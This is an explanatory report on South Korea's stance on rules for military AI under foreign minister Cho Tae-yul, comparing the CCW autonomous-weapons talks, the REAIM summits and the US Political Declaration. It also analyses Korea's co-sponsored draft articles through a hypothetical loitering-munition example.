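# Cho Tae-yul, REAIM and South Korea's position on binding rules for military AI

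## What were the three processes, and what was South Korea's part in each?

By 2023, three international processes were dealing with the use of artificial intelligence in war. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of weapon, were discussing weapons that find and attack targets on their own. The Netherlands and South Korea had started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which brought companies, academics and campaigners together with governments. The United States was collecting endorsements for its Political Declaration on military AI. South Korea took part in all three, and in September 2024 its foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul.

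The CCW is the only one of the three processes that can produce a treaty. REAIM and the Political Declaration produce voluntary norms, which governments endorse without taking on a legal obligation. A government active in all three might see the voluntary texts as preparation for binding rules or as a substitute for them, and it could host a summit with either view.

Cho Tae-yul was foreign minister for only part of the period covered here. *Former Ministers*, from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates his term from 12 January 2024 to 18 July 2025. His predecessor, Park Jin, left office on 10 January 2024. His successor, Cho Hyun, took office on 19 July 2025, according to the ministry's *Profile*, so "Minister Cho" in a document from August 2025 or later refers to Cho Hyun.

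### The CCW and its expert group

The debate in the CCW starts from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already applies to any weapon. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and never to aim at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing carefully, and calling off the attack if the facts change. Each rule requires a judgment about a particular situation. If a weapon selects its target after launch, the commander has to make that judgment before anyone knows the circumstances of the attack.

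CCW parties have been arguing over whether this calls for new law. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch recounts in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then created a standing Group of Governmental Experts. The group agreed early that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It has been much slower to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes long arguments in 2025 over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description, while most states wanted it removed because a weapon that only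 maims people or wrecks buildings raises the same problems. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify targets as well as selecting and engaging them, because they feared it would otherwise include guided missiles. By that December, the expert group's running draft, *Rolling text* (2025), included "identify, select, and engage", with the caveat that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

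These fights look pedantic, but they settle which weapons a future instrument would touch.

In November 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group the mandate that governed its work throughout Cho's term. The mandate, as reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, required the group to reach consensus on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" are components of an agreement, well short of a finished text. "Without prejudging its nature" meant that no government had to agree in advance whether the result would be a treaty protocol, a political statement or something in between. A state could therefore spend three years refining the wording of a prohibition without accepting that the prohibition would bind it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the meetings, noted that the parties kept civil society out of the talks on this mandate.

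The group's report was due in 2026. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, the previous year's SIPRI chapter, Palayer and Bruun (2025) attribute the good mood of the 2024 sessions largely to that distant deadline, because nobody had to agree to anything yet. Support was growing for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. States still disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier and whether the rules should be legally binding.

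The CCW is slow because it works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The clearest case so far is the review conference of November 2026, where about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules within a short time and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting through the last night. A proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Then Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and "elaborate" replaced it at about 3:30 a.m., while a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies also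 report that the conference ended with two more years of talks and left the legal force of any outcome open.

South Korea took part in this process as a party to the treaty. It also co-wrote draft articles on autonomous weapons, which it submitted in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### REAIM

The first REAIM summit was held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), the Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised it, South Korea co-hosted it, and about 2,000 delegates attended. *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (2023) cites more than 40 sessions and participants from over 80 countries.

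Its subject was much wider than the CCW's. A month earlier, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) had explained that the two countries were calling the meeting because advanced armed forces could not do without AI, but its use brought risks if it led to a loss of human control or an escalation of violence. Both risks can arise without a weapon that fires by itself. For example, software may rank possible targets and pass the list to an officer for approval. Because a human approves each strike, the system falls outside the usual description of an autonomous weapon, but the officer may have only a few seconds per name and a habit of trusting the machine. According to Palayer and Bruun, the international discussion began to widen in 2023 from autonomous weapons to AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. They say reported uses in Ukraine and Gaza have made this wider discussion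 pressing, though the war in Gaza began after the Hague summit and cannot have been a reason for holding it.

A broad subject probably also made it easier to get rivals to sign. The summit's outcome, the Call to Action, committed governments to little more than taking responsible use seriously and continuing to talk. According to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published by Just Security, 57 states backed it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters put the figure at more than 60 and called the document "modest". Human rights experts and academics objected that it was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones or the danger of AI escalating a conflict. Those are fair criticisms of the text, but the United States and China both signed it, which has not happened with any later REAIM document. According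 to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, only the United States, of the two, endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit, and neither endorsed the outcome of the third summit, in Spain in February 2026.

Governments agree on the wording of a REAIM text, and each then decides whether to endorse it. China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint in 2024 deprived it of an important supporter but could not block it. The same refusal in the CCW would have blocked it.

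South Korea's share in founding REAIM is a little uncertain. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed a leading role for Korea and the Netherlands together, and RSIS likewise treats the summits as the work of two middle powers. Palayer and Bruun credit the launch to the Netherlands alone, while Just Security, in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, describes the United States as a key founder. The Dutch announcements from early 2023 are consistent with the Netherlands leading and Korea being a partner from the planning stage. Korea's more distinctive contribution was to turn a single conference into a series. At The Hague, Park announced that Korea would host a second summit, as recorded in the Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023* (2023).

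### The Political Declaration

The United States unveiled its declaration at the same summit, on 16 February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) give the fullest commentary on it in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both worked at the Pentagon and Steene had helped to develop the text, so their account is a good guide to the drafters' intentions but a poor source of criticism. They stress that the declaration is broad, with "military AI capabilities" covering weapons as well as tools for intelligence, payroll, recruitment and promotion.

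The November 2023 version of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures, most of them about how a defence ministry should run its own projects. States should carry out legal reviews or take similar steps so that their forces use AI consistently with humanitarian law. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have grave consequences. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use and be rigorously tested for that use throughout its life. If it keeps learning after deployment, its owners should check that critical safety features have not degraded. Operators need enough training to resist automation bias, the tendency to approve whatever a machine recommends. Forces should also be able to disengage or switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.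 The measure on transparency gives outsiders no right of inspection; Steene and Jenks explain that it concerns a state's own defence personnel.

None of the declaration's ten measures prohibits a weapon, which is the main difference in substance from the two-tier approach under discussion in the CCW. The declaration is also not law. Steene and Jenks write that it neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations. Endorsing governments do undertake to implement the measures, to publish "appropriate information" about how they are doing so, and to go on meeting, but the text has no deadline and no procedure for checking. Endorsers are to promote the measures elsewhere "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora", so a government could endorse the declaration without giving up any position it held in the CCW.

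South Korea endorsed the declaration in November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November, and the U.S. State Department (2023) included the Republic of Korea in the longer list it issued on the 13th. Counts from those weeks vary between 45 and 47 as more states joined. The Asia Business Daily reported in *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* that China, Russia and North Korea were absent.

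The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024, when Cho was already minister. The law firm Akin Gump, in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), reported 161 participants from 60 countries and plans for three working groups led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Korea chaired none of them. As an endorser it very likely attended the plenary, but Akin Gump's summary does not list the delegations, and evidence that Korea joined this or any later meeting is lacking. In October 2024 the US deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said there were close to 60 endorsers, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).

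Just Security wrote in February 2026 that with the change of US administration in 2025 "the process stopped", and no sign has emerged since of another plenary, a working-group meeting or a new endorsement. Washington's wider attitude makes a revival unlikely for now. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, warning of "a global governance regime" over a critical technology. It had supported the resolution's predecessor. The declaration has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so Korea's endorsement presumably still stands, but Korea has lost the forum that was supposed to come with it.

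### The three side by side

| | CCW expert group | REAIM | Political Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lethal autonomous weapons | Military AI in general | Military AI and autonomy in general |
| Participants | States; the treaty has 128 parties | States, companies, academics, civil society | Endorsing states, close to 60 in October 2024 |
| How states agree a text | By consensus, so one objection is enough to block it | Governments settle the wording, then each chooses whether to endorse | The United States developed the text with allies; others choose whether to endorse |
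| Legal force | Open; a protocol would bind the states that join it | None | None |
| South Korea's role | Treaty party, co-author of draft articles in 2023 | Co-host in 2023, host in 2024 | Endorser from November 2023, no working-group chair |

Nearly everything in the bottom row predates Cho. Under Park Jin, South Korea co-hosted the Hague summit, promised to hold the next one, put its name to the draft articles in Geneva and endorsed the Political Declaration. The CCW mandate, which does not address legal force, also dates from Park's last months, and since the CCW works by consensus, Korea had at least not objected to it. The 2026 summit in Spain and review conference in Geneva came after Cho had left. Cho was minister for the period in between, beginning eight months before the summit that South Korea had promised under Park.

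## How did Cho and the Seoul summit relate REAIM to the other two processes?

Cho's three speeches at the Seoul summit in September 2024 don't mention the Political Declaration, the CCW or the CCW's expert group. He seems not to have discussed them in any interview or press conference either, so his view has to be inferred from what he wanted REAIM to do. One paragraph of the summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, describes REAIM and the other two processes as complementary but doesn't say which of them, if any, should produce binding rules.

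### Cho's speeches

In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* on 9 September, Cho (2024) told delegates that AI was changing the whole conduct of military operations, "emerging as our strategist, field commander, and soldiers". He thought norms were urgent because world politics was also becoming more volatile. He set the summit three tasks, which he called the three A's: assessment, application and anchoring governance.

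Assessment meant reaching a balanced understanding of how AI affects international peace and security, so that states could agree on "minimum guardrails". Cho gave three examples: AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, undermine international peace or threaten human civilization. Few people would dispute these, and a government could accept them all without changing any of its weapons programmes.

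Cho was more specific about application. He wanted delegates to work out what "responsible" means in practice, and he listed measures for them to discuss. One was legal review, a check, before a force adopts a weapon, on whether international law would forbid it. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) explains that this is difficult because few countries have the capacity to carry out such reviews, and because AI is a general-purpose technology, much harder to define than a missile. Cho also listed safeguards against misuse, and mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making "life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight". That last item is very close to the CCW expert group's subject. Diplomats in Geneva had been arguing about it for years, which Cho didn't mention when he put it on REAIM's agenda.

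Anchoring governance meant finding a framework to hold the guardrails and measures in place. Cho said the technology moves so fast that it needs "agile governance", which states cannot provide without companies, academics and civil society. He called this mix of participants REAIM's unique strength. He did not define "agile", but the word usually means rules that governments can revise quickly. That favours guidelines and political commitments over treaties that take years to negotiate and ratify. A short treaty could still fit if it fixed the principles and left the technical detail to guidance, but Cho would probably have chosen another word if a binding protocol had been his priority.

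Cho did not ask for a new treaty, although at the end of his speech he held up the Geneva Conventions, which are binding treaties, as an example of what states can achieve with a common purpose. The lesson he drew from the Conventions, then 75 years old, was about unity and timing. They came only after world wars had killed countless people, and he wanted states to develop norms for AI "before our time is up".

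Cho used his strongest wording at that evening's reception, where he said military AI demanded checks and balances "in the form of rules, norms and principles on responsible use" (Cho, 2024, *Welcome Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). "Rules" could equally mean law or a code of conduct, and a toast is weak evidence for either reading.

In his closing speech on 10 September, *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) presented the Blueprint as the answer to the 2023 Call to Action and as a foundation to build on. He said the next steps would be "translating principles into concrete actions and developing measures for implementation". He also looked forward to recommendations in 2025 from REAIM's Global Commission, an expert body that the Netherlands had set up after the first summit. He did not list turning the principles into law as a next step, and he did not say whether implementation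 would take place in REAIM, among the Political Declaration's endorsers or in Geneva.

Cho's predecessor, Park, had been more open about the American text. Closing the Hague summit in 2023, he said Korea appreciated US efforts to develop a political declaration. Korea had since endorsed it, so Cho's silence is unlikely to signal disapproval. He may have thought a host should not promote a US-led document with a Chinese delegation present, but that is a guess.

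### What the Blueprint did with the other processes

In paragraph 19 of the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024), endorsers acknowledge the REAIM summits, the Political Declaration, the CCW expert group, and discussions in the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament. They also take note of a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. They stress that all these initiatives "should be synergistic and complementary" and "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora".

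That last phrase matches the Political Declaration word for word and, like the Declaration, leaves every government's position in the CCW unchanged. The drawback is that paragraph 19 does not assign any subject to any process or specify whether REAIM's principles should feed into a CCW instrument.

Three other paragraphs concern the form of future rules. In paragraph 10, endorsers commit to further discussions on measures for responsible AI, "including through international normative frameworks", which could mean a treaty or a political declaration. In paragraph 12, they reassure governments and arms makers that work on responsible AI can go on in parallel with research and innovation and need not hamper them. In paragraph 18, they recognise the need for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance to keep up with the technology, which is close to Cho's agile governance. None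 of these paragraphs excludes binding rules, though the emphasis on flexibility and innovation suits voluntary norms better.

The South Korean foreign ministry kept to this vocabulary. It reported that Vice Minister Cho Koo-rae told a regional REAIM meeting in Seoul in 2025 that states should form norms from a "comprehensive and balanced perspective", because military AI can bring either instability or innovation.

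Korean officials were more direct than their minister about the Political Declaration. Lee reported for Reuters, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, that they said much of the Blueprint overlapped with principles set out elsewhere, such as the US declaration. According to Lee, the summit differed in aiming to sustain a discussion among many kinds of participant that no single nation or entity dominates. On this reading, REAIM offered similar principles in a more neutral setting, which might attract governments that would never join an American initiative.

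The officials were right about the overlap. Both documents contain commitments to international law, human responsibility and safeguards against bias and malfunction, and both deal with legal review, testing and training. The Blueprint adds several subjects:

- **Proliferation.** Endorsers stress the need to prevent AI from helping states or terrorist groups to acquire weapons of mass destruction.
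- **Nuclear decisions.** Humans should keep control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" makes this wider than a ban on automated launch, since it would also cover software that warns a president of an incoming attack.
- **Capacity-building.** Endorsers commit to cooperation that narrows the gap in knowledge between countries, so that developing countries can take a full part in the talks.
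- **Data.** States and others need to discuss policies for collecting, storing, exchanging and deleting the data that military AI depends on.

The Blueprint is broader than the declaration, but its endorsers promise less. Endorsers of the declaration promise to implement it. In the Blueprint, the verb "commit" introduces only three of the 20 paragraphs, and the commitments are to further discussion, cooperation on capacity-building and continued dialogue. The other paragraphs begin with words such as "affirm", "recognize" and "stress". Paragraph 10 lists testing, national oversight and training as subjects for future talks. This fits Cho's description of the document as a foundation, but Korea had already accepted more demanding voluntary terms in the US declaration in 2023 than the ones it offered other states in 2024.

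Like the declaration, the Blueprint does not prohibit any weapon. The clause closest to the CCW's subject is about maintaining "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but the Blueprint does not define "appropriate".

### Who endorsed it, and the argument over voluntary principles

Of the 96 states that attended, 61 endorsed the Blueprint. They included the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine, according to Daum's Korea Herald story *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China joined the ministerial roundtable but declined to endorse the Blueprint. India and Israel also attended without endorsing it. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

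Observers could only guess at China's reasons. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests that Beijing did not want limits on its military AI while US controls were restricting its access to advanced chips, and that it prefers UN-led frameworks to ones it sees as Western. The second explanation is awkward for the Korean strategy, which was supposed to reassure governments with this concern by offering a setting that no single nation dominated. A paragraph acknowledging a US-led declaration that China had never endorsed may have weakened that reassurance.

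Critics doubted that the endorsements were worth much. Experts told The Japan Times that there was no guarantee that the endorsing states would follow a non-binding text, given the military advantages that AI offers. RSIS objected that the Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no institution to carry it out and no money, and concluded that without resources it could not advance governance at all. It proposed working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts (South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom). Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) called the principles the lowest common denominator and found it telling that so many governments had still refused them. It also quotes Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that companies were selling the systems in need of regulation just outside the summit's doors.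 The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) also mentions an exhibition in the hotel lobby where Korean companies promoted their products to visitors.

Campaigners for a treaty also complain that voluntary principles let governments look active while avoiding law. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such groups, made this complaint about the Political Declaration in 2023, saying in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the US text fell "drastically short" of what most states in UN discussions had called for. The complaint is harder to make about the Blueprint, because its endorsers expressly acknowledge the Geneva talks. But that acknowledgement is easy to give, and the Blueprint puts no pressure on anyone to finish the talks.

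The main reply came from Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, who called the Blueprint an incremental step. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported his warning that "by going too fast, too soon" its promoters risked losing many countries. In the same report, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that "we will never have the whole world on board". Persi Paoli advised keeping the text modest so that states would stay, while Brekelmans accepted that some would leave and wanted to discuss how to deal with those that did not comply.

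Carnegie Council also makes a more positive case for voluntary instruments, arguing that experience with drone warfare suggests policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may do more than regulation to maintain ethical limits in practice. That is plausible, because officers follow procedures and training more directly than treaty articles. But the argument supports detailed instructions inside armed forces, and the Blueprint contains none. The Blueprint also does not require governments to report what they have done, so there is no good way to tell whether any of the 61 has changed its practice.

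The best evidence that REAIM and the Political Declaration had an effect comes from diplomacy. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* credits them with drawing wider attention to military AI at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in late 2024.

### The test at A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, gives some evidence on Persi Paoli's warning that more demanding texts could drive states away. The summit aimed to move from principles to practical steps, as Cho had urged, and support fell. At the close, only 35 of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the outcome, compared with nearly two thirds in Seoul, as Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The count rose to 40 later that month,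 and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, eventually listed 45. South Korea was among the initial endorsers, but the United States and China were not, and neither appears on the later list.

The new document, *Pathways to Action*, is more practical. It invites states to assess risks before deploying a system and to build testing requirements into procurement. It says operators should have structured training before they use a system in operations, and states should keep audit trails and arrange for incident reporting. It also encourages states to appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the document was non-binding. Her account directly supports Persi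 Paoli's view.

Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had also made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government sees the need for restrictions but does not want to limit itself while its adversaries press ahead. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) adds that the organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025 and that momentum faded during the delay.

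The warning does not explain the two most important absences well. China had already refused the vaguer Blueprint, so the extra detail cannot explain its absence from the list. The United States had put similar recommendations into its own Political Declaration, so they are unlikely to have kept it away in 2026. A new administration hostile to international AI governance is a much better explanation. Going slowly may have kept some smaller states in the process, but it did not keep China or the United States.

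*Pathways* also drops the Blueprint's clause on human control over nuclear decisions, with no visible benefit. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and notes that all of them opposed or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Yet the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan had all endorsed the clause in Seoul. Three of the four endorsed *Pathways*, and the fourth did not endorse it even with the clause removed.

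*Pathways* also explains REAIM's place among the other processes more clearly than Cho or the Blueprint did. Its endorsers describe REAIM as a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement and reinforce parallel initiatives. They note the continuing work of the CCW expert group and two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, but do not mention the Political Declaration. The passage covers developments since the Seoul summit, and the declaration's process had stalled by then.

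The cooperation that paragraph 19 called for was slow to appear. A year after Seoul, SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI more broadly. In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) still described the various efforts as overlapping and dispersed, and warned that more of them could bring fatigue and lost momentum. Kenya has announced a fourth REAIM summit, to be held in Nairobi in April 2027. At UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Russia called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

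## What rules on autonomous weapons did South Korea support, and would they bind?

South Korea supported banning autonomous weapons that no one could ever use lawfully, and regulating the rest. The detailed rules it co-sponsored would have created no binding obligations beyond those already in international humanitarian law. In its main statements from 2022 to 2025, it neither asked for a treaty nor ruled one out.

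South Korea set out its position most fully on 24 May 2024, four months into Cho's term, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, which the UN published with those of other governments. The submission was made in the country's name, so it shows the government's position under Cho but not necessarily his own wording. Its working definition covered weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that steers itself to a particular tank chosen by an operator falls outside that definition.

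Korea then took the two-tier approach. It gave two examples of weapons that nobody can use lawfully: those that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to fighters beyond any military purpose, and those that are inherently indiscriminate. It called for "continued discussion" on how to regulate all other autonomous weapons. A ban defined this way would mostly repeat existing law, because using such weapons is already illegal. It would add something if it also stopped states from developing or buying them, but Korea did not say how far the ban should reach.

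South Korea was firmer about reducing risk. It wrote that states "will need" to introduce measures including training for military personnel, a responsible chain of human command and control throughout a weapon's life, and safeguards such as data protection. It also wanted governments to share their national policies and the lessons they had learned. It did not say whether these measures should appear in a treaty, a political declaration or each country's military manuals.

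In the document's last paragraph, Korea named REAIM and the Political Declaration and asked that all such efforts complement one another and work "synergistically". The Blueprint for Action used nearly the same wording at the Seoul summit less than four months later. Cho's government also included the CCW expert group in the document, calling it the central forum for autonomous weapons.

### The draft articles

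Korea referred readers to a joint working paper for its "basic position". The paper's history goes back to August 2022, when Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*. That proposal drew heavily on conclusions that the expert group had already reached by consensus. Its last paragraph said cautiously that treaty parties would "intend to" implement the principles "as appropriate" in their national systems, share their experience voluntarily and keep the principles under review.

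The same six governments reworked much of this material in their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It looks far more like a treaty, with numbered articles and frequent use of "must". Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined the sponsors by the 2024 version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Czechia became the eleventh sponsor in 2025, according to the group's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The title stayed the same, though the sponsors may have changed the articles. Korea's submission cites the second revision; the first, dated 13 March 2023, has seven articles.

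Article 1 deals with weapons that nobody should build. Designers must not make an autonomous weapon to:

- target civilians or civilian property, or spread terror among civilians;
- carry out attacks that would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm;
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

The word "invariably" makes this test very easy to pass. A weapon that caused excessive harm in nine uses out of ten would pass, although each of those nine attacks could still be illegal. The rest of the article is stricter, allowing states to develop autonomous weapons only if commanders can anticipate and control their effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. To that end, developers should test the weapon rigorously, submit it to legal review, and consider limiting its targets, running time and area of operation and adding a mechanism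 that makes it destroy or deactivate itself.

Articles 2 to 6 cover use and accountability. Article 7 states that the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation".

The text uses "must" repeatedly, but the word does not create an obligation. A rule binds a state when the state has joined a treaty containing it, or when it is customary law, meaning a general practice that states follow in the belief that the law requires it. Article 4, for example, forbids a commander to order an attack after judging that the civilian harm would be excessive. That duty comes from the existing rule of proportionality and would remain if the sponsors deleted Article 4. By contrast, states that join the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons accept a ban on a particular weapon, whether or not they think the general law already forbids it.

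Article 1 casts doubt on the claim that the draft only restates the law. It starts from a rule against *using* certain weapons, but then lists weapons that must not be *designed*. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, which is not quite a ban on designing them. If "must not be designed" goes further than existing law, Article 7 cancels the added obligation.

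Governments care whether a text says "must" or "should". In August 2026, Türkiye complained that "must" was replacing "should" in the expert group's draft, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Türkiye doubted that most of the obligations under discussion had become customary law, and asked for a clause stating that the text does not create, alter or expand any state's obligations. Korea and its co-sponsors had written a similar clause three years earlier.

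### A loitering munition near a town

An example makes the other articles easier to follow. Suppose an armoured column is approaching a town, and the defending commander has a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. The commander sets it to search an area of countryside six kilometres by three for tanks and armoured carriers for ninety minutes, and to strike without anyone approving the target it finds.

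A munition sent to attack tanks is an autonomous weapon under Korea's definition if the commander chooses only that category and the machine chooses which vehicle to hit. Its status was less certain under the expert group's August 2026 draft, which would exclude a weapon if the attacker determines "the specific target or specific group of targets". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that some governments could read "group" as "tanks in general", which would exclude this munition from the talks altogether. Pakistan said a munition sent after a category of objects across a wide area was the paradigm case of what the group was supposed to address.

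Under Article 3, the commander must intend to hit military objectives, so "any vehicle heading for the town" would be an illegal instruction. The munition must also be reliable enough for the conditions. If it did well in desert trials but mistakes grain lorries for troop carriers here, the commander cannot use it. The sponsors asked only for "adequate reliability" and set no maximum error rate.

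The commander then has to weigh the expected harm under Article 4. Relevant facts include how many civilians and enemy vehicles are likely to be inside the box during those ninety minutes, how well the software tells them apart, and what the explosion would do to people nearby. A launch against twenty tanks on an empty plain is easy to justify, but the expected harm may rule out a launch against two tanks beside a road full of families leaving town.

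Even if the launch is lawful so far, Article 5 requires the commander to assess which precautions are feasible. The commander might move the box away from the road, wait until night, warn residents, monitor the munition in flight or pick a smaller warhead that would work equally well. Under the same article, an autonomous weapon may itself be a precaution, for instance if the only alternative is an artillery barrage. Under Article 2, reliance on the software must also be in good faith and show due diligence, which depends partly on the alternatives and the urgency. A commander with a piloted drone at hand and an hour to spare has a weaker case for relying on the software than one about to be overrun. Article 6 adds a responsible chain of command, a way to report possible violations, and investigations.

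The articles would still allow the commander to launch the munition near a town without anyone confirming which vehicle it targets. They would allow this even if the commander expected some civilian deaths, as long as those deaths were not excessive.

A bus of evacuees might stop behind one of the tanks forty minutes after launch. If an operator is watching and can intervene, the existing duty to call off an attack when the facts change will apply. But if the enemy has jammed the link, nobody will know about the bus. The draft lists monitoring as something commanders may find feasible, but does not require it for every attack.

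### Does the law require a human?

In the most contestable sentence of its submission, Korea wrote that "a degree of human involvement" is "not necessarily a requirement" for complying with humanitarian law. What matters would depend on the case, and the central tests would be distinction, proportionality and precautions.

A sensible reading of this is that the law sets no fixed amount of human involvement and does not require a person at the moment of firing. Read literally, it means that an attack could be lawful with no human involvement at all, but Korea can hardly have meant that, since the same submission calls for a chain of human command and control throughout a weapon's life. An annex to the March 2023 draft articles also repeats the expert group's 2019 conclusion that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law.

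There is a good case for that narrower claim. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile over open sea. If its defences reliably hit only missiles, waiting for a sailor to press a button makes the ship less safe and protects no civilians. Humanitarian law governs whom an attack may harm and what care the attacker must take, and the machine's speed may serve both aims here. But someone still decided to switch the system on in those waters against that kind of threat. The example shows that people can exercise their judgement before an attack begins, but it doesn't show that the law can do without that judgement.

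The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues, contrary to Korea's sentence, that the law requires a person to assess each attack in its context. Proportionality is the clearest reason, because the longer a weapon searches after launch, the less the commander's judgement relates to the eventual attack. Brazil similarly noted in August 2026 that a munition able to loiter for hours or days may strike in circumstances very different from those its operator knew about. This hardly matters for the missile over open sea, but it may determine whether people on the bus behind the tank survive.

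Cho's call in Seoul for "appropriate human oversight" of life-and-death decisions is compatible with the submission. The submission concerned the legal minimum, while Cho was describing what governments should aim for, and a government can hold its forces to a higher standard than the law does. The word "appropriate" also allows oversight to vary with the case, as Korea said human involvement should.

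In the example of the town, Cho's words most naturally suggest that someone should be able to step in before the munition kills people. Korea's legal position, however, would allow the launch without that person if the commander had good grounds to expect a lawful result. Rules that only restate the law would therefore not guarantee the oversight Cho wanted. That oversight would require either a voluntary commitment, which REAIM could supply, or new law, which Cho did not ask for.

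The expert group's 2026 draft was more specific about human control than Korea had been. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph under which a responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, with limits on the type of target, the time and area of operation, and the number of engagements. Türkiye wanted to restore a sentence explaining that human control does not mean constant, direct control, a view close to the best reading of Korea's 2024 position.

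### The Red Cross alternative

In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) supported all the elements in the group's draft and called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument in 2027. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and a requirement that states use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature.

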